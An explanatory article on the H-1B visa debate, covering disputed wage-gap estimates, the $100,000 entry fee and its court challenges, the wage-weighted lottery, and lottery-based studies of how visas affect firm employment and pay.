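Another problem is that a visa petition records a starting salary, while the Americans in the survey have been with their employers for years. In Borjas, in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*, the correction is

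corrected gap = measured gap + (share of Americans past their first year × extra pay they earn)

About 78.7% of the Americans had held their jobs for more than a year, and they earned 3.7% more than similar new starters. The corrected gap is −15.5 + 0.787 × 3.7, or −12.6%. Clemens corrects by about six points instead of three, because the Americans had been with their employers for over six years on average and, in other studies, pay rises by roughly 1% per year with the same employer. Economists have argued about that 1% figure since the 1980s, and neither correction is unreasonable.

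The largest remaining difference concerns bonuses. The petition records only guaranteed salary, but Americans in the survey report everything they earn, including bonuses, some share awards and second jobs. Clemens estimates that these extras add more than 7% to the base salary of comparable Americans. Borjas's reply covers second jobs, which matter very little, but bonuses and shares make up most of the extra income in technology. Subtracting Clemens's 7% from Borjas's corrected gap would leave visa holders earning about 6% less than similar Americans, close to He and Ozimek's figure.

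Clemens's result is also uncertain. It uses only fiscal 2021 and 2022, because the records for the next two years don't give the education of about a third of the workers. The 7.5% gap in the table has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the later corrections can only widen it, so a 6% premium could easily be zero. Borjas reports that leaving out the workers with missing education barely changes the revised estimate. All the authors also have a stake in the argument. Borjas worked on the visa overhaul as a White House economist in 2025, He and Ozimek's group favours more skilled immigration, and Clemens acknowledges support from the Peterson Institute, a think tank that generally favours open trade.

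The average pay gap is therefore probably small, but it varies widely by age. He and Ozimek found that visa holders aged 22 and 23 earned over 20% more than Americans of the same age. The advantage disappeared at around 34, and older visa holders earned less than their American peers. Two-thirds of lottery winners were 33 or younger, and nearly 70% of these had been students in the United States, compared with 10% of the older ones. So employers do not seem to be choosing young foreign graduates to save on wages. American graduates may still lose jobs to them, but the finding weakens the claim that visa holders' low pay explains why beginners are out of work.

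### Colleagues and outsourcing firms

Bourveau and colleagues avoided many of these problems by using payroll data to compare workers within the same company. They found that new H-1B workers in accounting had starting salaries about 10% lower than those of American colleagues in similar jobs. Borjas says the study covered one large firm, Deloitte & Touche, while Clemens says it covered four. According to Borjas, the payroll data did not show who held a visa, so the researchers inferred this by matching job titles, places and start dates with visa filings. Nobody has published a comparable study of a large software company.

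Critics have a stronger case against outsourcing firms, which supply staff to do other companies' computing work. Borjas's revised estimates put the gap at Wipro and Tech Mahindra at more than 35%. Visa holders earned an average of about $97,000 at Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, compared with about $170,000 at Meta and Apple. Replacing qualified Americans with visa holders is not evidence of a shortage. In 2015 the *New York Times* reported that Disney had laid off about 250 technology workers, some of whom had to train replacements on H-1B visas from an outsourcing company.

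But employers outside the 25 largest users made nearly three-quarters of the hires under the cap in those years, and the 25 include Amazon, Google and Meta as well as the outsourcing firms. The typical employer hired one visa holder in four years. Borjas finds a pay gap of nearly 20% at firms that hired only one, and concludes that low pay is not confined to outsourcing. But the estimate compares a small firm's visa holder with similar Americans at all employers, including Google. Small firms usually pay their American staff less than Google does, so part of the gap may reflect lower pay for everyone at these firms.

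A pay gap between visa holders and Americans would not show whether there is a shortage. Visa holders find it hard to change jobs because a new employer has to file a new petition. Borjas calculates that 9.4% of them switched employers in 2024, compared with 20% to 25% of similarly educated workers who leave a job in a year. The second figure includes people who stop working, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Still, the difficulty of moving gives employers monopsony power, which they could use to hold down visa holders' pay even if they could not find any American workers. And if visa holders earn the same as Americans, an employer might still prefer them because they are less likely to leave.

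### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employers paid $100,000 each. It applied for a year from 21 September. The evidence it cites combines several of the measures in this dispute. According to the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025):

- Computing workers made up 32% of the programme in fiscal 2003 and an average of over 65% in the latest five years.
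- Unemployment in computer occupations rose from 1.98% in 2019 to 3.02% in 2025.
- Recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering had more than double the unemployment rates of those in biology and art history.
- One study found that H-1B workers in entry-level posts cost 36% less than full-time, traditional workers.
- One software company won approval for more than 5,000 H-1B workers in fiscal 2025 while announcing over 15,000 layoffs.

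Unemployment in computing has risen, and this is the best of this evidence against a general shortage. The 36% figure compares entry-level posts with a wider group, much as the third line of the Dallas example does. Approvals can include renewals for existing staff, so they do not necessarily mean that a company was hiring foreigners while it dismissed Americans. The higher share of computing workers in the programme could reflect either a shortage or a preference for cheaper staff.

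The proclamation doesn't explain why the fee is $100,000, but Borjas's research provides a possible reason. In Borjas's model, an employer chooses the visa holder if the wages it saves over six years exceed the fee, after allowing for any difference in productivity. Similar Americans earn about $125,000, so paying a visa holder 15% less saves $18,750 a year, or $112,500 over six years. If 9.4% of visa holders leave each year, the employer can expect to keep one for about 4.75 years and save about $89,000. If the pay gap is 5%, the expected saving is about $30,000, and if there is no gap, the employer saves nothing on wages.

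All 85,000 visas could still be used despite the fee. If employers were willing to pay it for only three in ten of the 336,000 people in the fiscal 2026 lottery, that would be about 100,000 people. Borjas's revised estimate of the fee that would raise the most money is $97,000 to $154,000, down from $118,000 to $264,000 in the first version. Clemens calculates that correcting the pay gap in Borjas's model would reduce that fee to zero or even turn it into a small subsidy. In *Trump's Other Tariff*, the Cato Institute also criticises the link between the fee and the supposed savings from the pay gap.

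Economists also disagree about which employers would pay. A flat fee of $100,000 spread over six years is $16,700 a year, which adds 17% to a salary of $100,000 but only 8% to one of $200,000. Borjas therefore expects the fee to shift visas towards more skilled workers. Ozimek and He object that the firms that underpay their foreign staff most, especially older workers, would gain most from paying the fee. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on the pay gaps, which these economists dispute.

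Many employers could avoid the fee. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the immigration agency said the day after the proclamation that it applied only to petitions employers had not yet filed. In October the agency added that it did not cover people already in the country who were changing from another visa, such as foreign students. About 42% of the new visa holders Clemens studied were arriving in the United States for the first time, so the fee would not have applied to most of them.

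### The courts

The main legal question, whether the president can require the payment, has little to do with shortages. The law allows the president to bar foreigners from entering, and the government treated the payment as a condition of entry. Clemens argues that a compulsory payment of this size, with no link to administrative costs, is a tax, which would need an act of Congress.

A federal judge in Washington upheld the proclamation in December 2025. In June 2026 another federal judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). Some Republicans welcomed the decision because of its effect on occupations outside software and AI. Senator Lisa Murkowski said that remote school districts in Alaska relied on the visa for teachers (California Telegraph, *US lawmakers cheer as court blocks USD 100,000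 H-1B fee*). The White House said it expected to win on appeal, but in July an appeals court refused to reinstate the fee while the appeal was pending (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026).

The proclamation was due to expire in September 2026. Instead, the administration renewed the fee and added restrictions, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026). Anderson runs the National Foundation for American Policy, which opposes such limits. One of the new measures orders federal agencies to scrutinise H-1B employers that have laid off American workers (Law360, *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits*). This comes closer to testing for a shortage than anything in the original programme, although a company can lay off salespeople and still be short of engineers.

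### Changes through ordinary regulation

The administration has also pursued the same aims through regulations, which don't rely on the president's power to bar entry. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a fee of $103,265 for every petition under the cap, including those for people with American master's degrees. The fee would raise about $8.8 billion a year from 85,000 petitions. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) justifies it as recovering the costs of running the immigration system, which would not require the department to show that American workers are available.

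Foreign graduates can usually work for a year after their degree without an H-1B visa, and for two more years in technical fields. In October DHS proposed charging $70,000 for this work permission and another $30,000 in technical fields, according to Law360's *DHS Eyes Up To $100K Foreign Student Work Program Fee*. Together, the two proposals would cover the students the proclamation left out.

Since the fiscal 2027 draw, held in spring 2026, the lottery has given more entries to people with higher wage levels. A person whose offered pay reaches Level IV, the highest, gets four entries, Level III three, Level II two and Level I one. If 100 people competed for 25 visas, with 30 of them at Level I, 50 at Level II, 12 at Level III and eight at Level IV, each would have had a 25% chance under the old lottery. Under the new one they would have 198 entries in total, so the chance would be roughly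 13% at Level I, 25% at Level II, 38% at Level III and 51% at Level IV.

The new rule gives the programme something like a pay test, since employers who badly need someone can improve the odds by offering more. But the test compares pay only within an occupation and area. In a hypothetical case, a new AI engineer on $150,000 in San Francisco could be at Level I and get one entry, while a systems analyst on $110,000 in a small city could be at Level IV and get four. The rule also favours experienced people over beginners. That fits the evidence that experienced developers are scarcer, though the rule does not measure scarcity.

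The Labor Department also wants to raise the prevailing wage at all four levels. In mid-November 2026 the White House budget office was reviewing its rule, often the last stage before publication, according to the Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026). Trump's first administration tried twice to raise the levels. Its October 2020 rule moved them to the 45th, 62nd, 78th and 95th percentiles, but courts struck it down because the department had skipped the usual public consultation. A January 2021 rule set them lower, at the 35th, 53rd, 72nd and 90th percentiles, but it never took effect.

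Higher wage levels would prevent the lowest-paid uses of the visa, including much of the outsourcing business, without raising costs for firms that already pay well. They could also exclude new graduates whose pay is normal for their age, because a minimum near the median is more than most beginners of any nationality earn. A statistic critics often cite counts everyone at the two lowest levels as paid below the local median. That count would be wrong under the 2021 levels, which would have put only Level I below the median.

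## What visa lotteries show about jobs and pay

Comparing visa holders' pay with Americans' pay cannot show whether an American would otherwise have had the job, and neither can comparing firms that hire visa holders with other firms. In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022), Doran, Gelber and Isen found from tax records that firms hiring new H-1B workers between 2003 and 2008 had 423 employees on average, against 22 for all firms. The firms hiring H-1B workers also grew faster and patented more. The visas may have helped them grow, or growing firms may have wanted more visas.

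Researchers can use the H-1B lottery to separate these explanations. When luck decides which employers get a visa, winners and losers should be alike on average in everything else, including their prospects. A later difference in hiring that is too large to be chance must then come from the visas. Raymond and Dillon similarly used the dates of contract reviews to study Copilot.

Suppose 100 small firms each apply for one visa and 50 of them win. A year later, a researcher compares the winners' total staff, including the visa holders, with the losers' total staff.

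| Winners' extra staff per visa | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More than 1 | The losers left the post empty, and the winners also hired other people |
| 1 | The losers left the post empty, and no other worker lost out at the winning firm |
| 0 | The losers filled the post with someone else |
| Less than 0 | The visa holder took the place of more than one other worker |

A firm that loses the lottery can still fill the job with a foreign worker by hiring a graduate on a student work permit, bringing in someone from an office abroad or recruiting a visa holder from another company.

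### Whether a visa adds a job at the firm

The first lotteries, in 2005 and 2006, were small. The immigration agency accepted applications in order of arrival until they reached the cap, then drew lots among those that had arrived on the last day. Nobody could know in advance which day that would be. Doran and colleagues studied the 2,750 firms in these draws, where the odds of winning ranged from 4% to 98%. To isolate luck, they calculated

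chance wins = visas won − (applications × odds of winning)

A firm with four applications at odds of 55% would expect 2.2 visas. If it won three, it had 0.8 chance wins.

Among firms with ten or fewer employees, each extra visa reduced the number of other workers by about 1.5 in the first year. Counting the visa holder, total staff fell by about half a person. The estimate is consistent with each visa holder replacing one other worker, but not with the jobs otherwise staying empty. Doran and colleagues suggest that visa holders may replace more than one person because they work harder, perhaps to secure a green card. They also found no meaningful increase in patents, which is evidence against the idea that these workers had skills the firms could not find elsewhere.

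Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025) found a very different result in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, which studies the April 2007 lottery. Employers sent in 123,480 applications for 65,000 places in two days, so the agency put all of them into the draw. Mahajan and colleagues matched about 20,000 of the firms to census records and found that each win added 0.83 workers, an effect that lasted at least five years.

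Doran and colleagues also made a rougher estimate for the 2007 lottery. The table shows the change in total staff, including the visa holder, for each extra visa, with the 95% range in brackets.

| Firms | Doran and colleagues, 2005 and 2006 lotteries | Doran and colleagues, 2007 lottery | Mahajan and colleagues, 2007 lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or fewer employees | −0.52 (−1.15 to 0.11) | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.27) | 1.01 (0.35 to 1.66) |
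| All sizes | −1.05 (−2.67 to 0.57) | 0.36 (−0.42 to 1.14) | 0.83 (−0.05 to 1.70) |

Across firms of all sizes, the two estimates for 2007 are compatible, and the range for even the higher one narrowly includes zero. But for the smallest firms, the two ranges do not overlap.

### Why the answers differ

Firms in the earlier draws were often seeking an additional H-1B worker for the season. In the main 2005 lottery, 63% had already obtained at least one that season, and the typical firm had two. In 2007 no firm in the draw had any new visas yet, so a small company could end up with none. A firm that already has two of the specialists it wanted may well use a third to do work that other applicants could do, while a firm with none may have to drop a project. Mahajan and colleagues therefore think that both results can be right and that extra visas for heavy users displace more workers than visas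 spread across many firms.

The agency returned the losing applications from the 2007 lottery without keeping a list, so both teams had to infer who lost from the wage forms that employers file with the Labor Department before applying for a visa. Some firms file these forms and never apply. Mahajan and colleagues removed forms that probably belonged to renewals, and dropped firms whose results were very unlikely. For example, a firm that actually entered seven applications had only about a 0.5% chance of winning none. Doran and colleagues did less of this cleaning, so their 2007 estimate is probably too low. Counting firms that never entered as losers tends to shrink the measured effect of winning towards zero, which looks like one-for-one replacement.

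Better records from the 2020 lotteries, for which the government kept a list of losers, support the higher estimate. Mahajan and colleagues found that in these lotteries, too, winning made firms larger and more likely to survive, and did not significantly change the number of US-born graduates they employed.

The studies also used different statistics. For 2005 and 2006, Doran and colleagues mainly estimated the effect on the median firm, because a few giant employers made averages unstable. Mahajan and colleagues estimated averages and counted firms that closed as having no staff. Firms whose applications all won were 2.5 percentage points more likely to stay in business than firms whose applications all lost. If winning a visa keeps one firm in 40 from closing and changes little at the others, average employment rises but the median hardly changes.

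Neither study provides much evidence about the companies at the centre of the political dispute. A firm with one application either gets a worker or doesn't, but a firm with 1,000 applications at even odds will nearly always win between 470 and 530, which is too little variation to measure an effect. Mahajan and colleagues found no effect at firms with 100 or more employees. According to Doran and colleagues, firms with 30 or fewer employees accounted for about a third of H-1B visas, so the clearest lottery results leave out most of the programme, including the outsourcing firms.

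### Which workers gain and lose

Even the study most favourable to employers does not suggest that most of the skilled posts would have stayed empty without the visas. Mahajan and colleagues found that for every 100 lottery wins, winning firms had 29 more foreign-born graduates, 10 more US-born graduates and 44 more workers without degrees. That is only 39 extra graduates for 100 visas that require a degree. Some visa holders never arrived or soon left, and some may have displaced other foreign staff. But firms that lost the lottery also found substitutes, including Mexicans and Canadians, who can use a separate visa.

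The two studies agree more closely on what happened to American workers. Mahajan and colleagues estimate that a lottery win changed the number of US-born graduates at a firm by between −0.09 and +0.29. Doran and colleagues could not observe citizenship directly, but when they inferred it, at least some of the displaced workers appeared to be foreign.

But totals can hide losses for particular people. Mahajan and colleagues followed everyone who worked at the smaller firms in 2006, including those who later left, and compared workers whose employer won the lottery for all its applications with workers whose employer won for none.

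| Staff at firms with up to 100 employees in 2006 | Effect on pay |
|---|---|
| Foreign-born graduates aged 40 or under, recently hired | +5.0% |
| US-born graduates aged 40 or under, recently hired | +4.1% |
| US-born graduates aged 40 or under, longer in the firm | −5.4% |
| Graduates over 40 | +1.3% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Workers without degrees | +3.1% |

The US-born graduates who lost pay were also 3.6 percentage points less likely to stay at the firm. They were only 4.2% of the existing staff, but one earning $100,000 would have been $5,400 a year worse off. The census records do not give occupations, so the effect on programmers alone could be larger or smaller. One of the five authors works at Amazon, a large user of the visa, but the paper is independent of that job.

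Doran and colleagues found that payroll per employee fell by about $4,900 at the smallest winning firms, and found weaker evidence that profits rose. This fits the critics' account of cheaper labour, but the result was not consistent when they used other methods. Mahajan and colleagues found no fall in average pay.

### Beyond the firm that wins

If a company hires a visa holder instead of a local developer, the developer may find a job at another company nearby, which a comparison of firms would miss but a comparison of cities would count. Peri, Shih and Sparber (2015), in *Foreign and Native Skilled Workers*, studied computing jobs in 238 American cities after the lotteries of 2007 and 2008. For every 100 H-1B posts that employers could not fill because of the cap, a city lost about 70 computing jobs held by foreign-born graduates and about 20 held by US-born graduates. If the two groups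 were interchangeable, the number of US-born workers should have risen. Peri and colleagues found little effect on pay.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because a city's luck in the lotteries averages out, as a large firm's does. Most of the variation came from how much each city relied on the visa before the lotteries, and cities full of technology firms differ from others in many ways. The period also included a deep recession. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that luck alone had no clear effect across all cities, but say it might have caused a mild decline in US-born employment in the most dependent ones. Their results are evidence against local programmers gaining much when employers lose visas, but they do not establish that those programmers are worse off.

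Some of the missing jobs may have gone abroad. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, estimated that American multinationals hire 0.4 employees abroad for every visa the government refuses them, and that the most international firms hire 0.9. She drew partly on the sharp cut in the visa cap in 2004. After the cut, firms that depended on skilled migrants increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than other firms did, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). At 0.4, refusing 100 visas creates 40 jobs overseas, which leaves at most 60 of the original posts for workers in the United States unless the firm expands. Small firms have fewer ways to hire abroad, and only 11% of the firms that Doran and colleagues studied were multinationals.

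Lottery studies also miss effects on the whole occupation, since extra programmers may hold down pay at both winning and losing firms. Measuring those effects takes an economic model. *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.* (Bound, Khanna and Morales, 2017) models the technology boom of the 1990s and simulates the economy without the immigration of computer scientists. In the simulation, American computer scientists' pay in 2001 was 2.6% to 5.1% higher and their employment in the field was 6.1% to 10.8% higher. For a developer earning the 2001 median of about $63,000, the pay difference would have been $1,600 to $3,200 a year.

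But immigration also raised the output of information technology goods by 1.9% to 2.5% and lowered their prices. Consumers, technology firms and workers whose skills complement programming gained, and Bound and colleagues conclude that American-born people as a whole were better off. In the simulation, a 1% rise in pay drew roughly 2% more Americans into computer science, so many of those whom immigration kept out of the field probably had other good jobs available. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how easily foreign and American programmers can replace each other, and the lottery studies disagree about this.

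### Why these effects do not reveal a shortage

The effect of migrants on jobs or pay doesn't show whether the market had a shortage or a glut before they came. The invented market for developers used earlier shows why. At $130,000 it is 150,000 people short. Each extra $1,000 of pay attracts 10,000 people and reduces the number firms want by 5,000, so the market balances at $140,000, with 1.85 million employed.

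Suppose first that pay is already $140,000, so there is no shortage, and 60,000 migrant developers arrive. Pay falls to $136,000, and firms employ 1.87 million developers, 20,000 more than before. Because the occupation now pays less, 40,000 locals have left it.

Now suppose that pay is still $130,000 but firms have 150,000 empty posts. The 60,000 migrants fill posts that nobody else wanted at that pay, so no local loses a job and total employment rises by 60,000 at once. But firms now have only 90,000 empty posts, so they raise pay more slowly. If every 1,000 empty posts push pay up by $50 a year, as in the earlier example, and demand stops growing, pay reaches about $133,200 after a year, instead of the $135,300 it would have reached without the migrants. Local developers' pay is therefore $2,100 lower, even though the shortage was real.

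In both cases, total employment rises and locals' pay is lower than it would otherwise have been. A researcher who found only these two effects could not tell which market they came from.

A firm can also gain from a visa when it has plenty of local applicants, because it may prefer a stronger foreign candidate. *Worker Selection and Skilled Immigration Policy* (Hegarty and Mehra, 2026) found that foreign-born workers in occupations that rely heavily on the H-1B earn more on average, which is consistent with employers sponsoring particularly productive people. If such a hire lets the firm take on a new client and two support staff, the lottery comparison will show three more jobs even if there is no shortage of developers.

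A finding of no effect can be just as misleading. If two firms each need a developer in a town with only one available, the firm that wins a visa can hire a migrant while the other hires the local. Both grow by one, so the comparison shows no effect, and the migrant seems to have taken a job the local would have had. Yet without the visa, one of the two posts would have stayed empty. In a national market, the losing firm might instead recruit a developer from a company that never entered the lottery, leaving that company with a vacancy the study does not measure. The findings of Doran and colleagues are therefore good evidence that individual firms could find a substitute for the worker they wanted, but weaker evidence that the country had enough programmers.

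### What the studies imply for the new fee

For an employer unwilling to pay $100,000, the new fee has the same effect as losing the lottery. Doran told CBS News that demand for available American workers could rise a great deal (*Will the Trump administration's $100,000 H-1B fee help Americans get jobs?*). Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest instead that many small firms would shrink, and Glennon's results suggest that multinationals would move some of the work abroad.

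The number of employers that would drop out is uncertain. *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that employers would pay for only 30% to 56% of the registrations to which the fee applies. Those made up about 60% of all registrations, so 58% to 74% of the total would remain. At the fiscal 2026 level of 336,000 people, that leaves 195,000 to 247,000, more than enough to fill the cap, so the fee would mainly change who gets the visas.

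People exempt from the fee are about 29 years old on average, compared with 34 for those subject to it, and 64% have at least a master's degree, compared with 12%. On its own, the fee would therefore shift visas towards younger graduates, who compete most directly with Americans looking for a first job. The new lottery does the opposite by favouring higher wage levels. Penn Wharton Budget Model's earlier *Projected Effects of the New (March 2026) H-1B Visa Lottery* (2026), which covers the lottery alone, projects no significant effect on the pay of US-born workers, including those in technical jobs, because slower productivity growth would cancel out the gain from less competition.

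These model forecasts could change if costs rise further. The Cato Institute (2026) calculates that some employers would owe more than $214,000 for a single worker if the proclamation and the fee that DHS proposed in August both applied. At that price, some visas might go unused, which would reduce the number of new H-1B workers.
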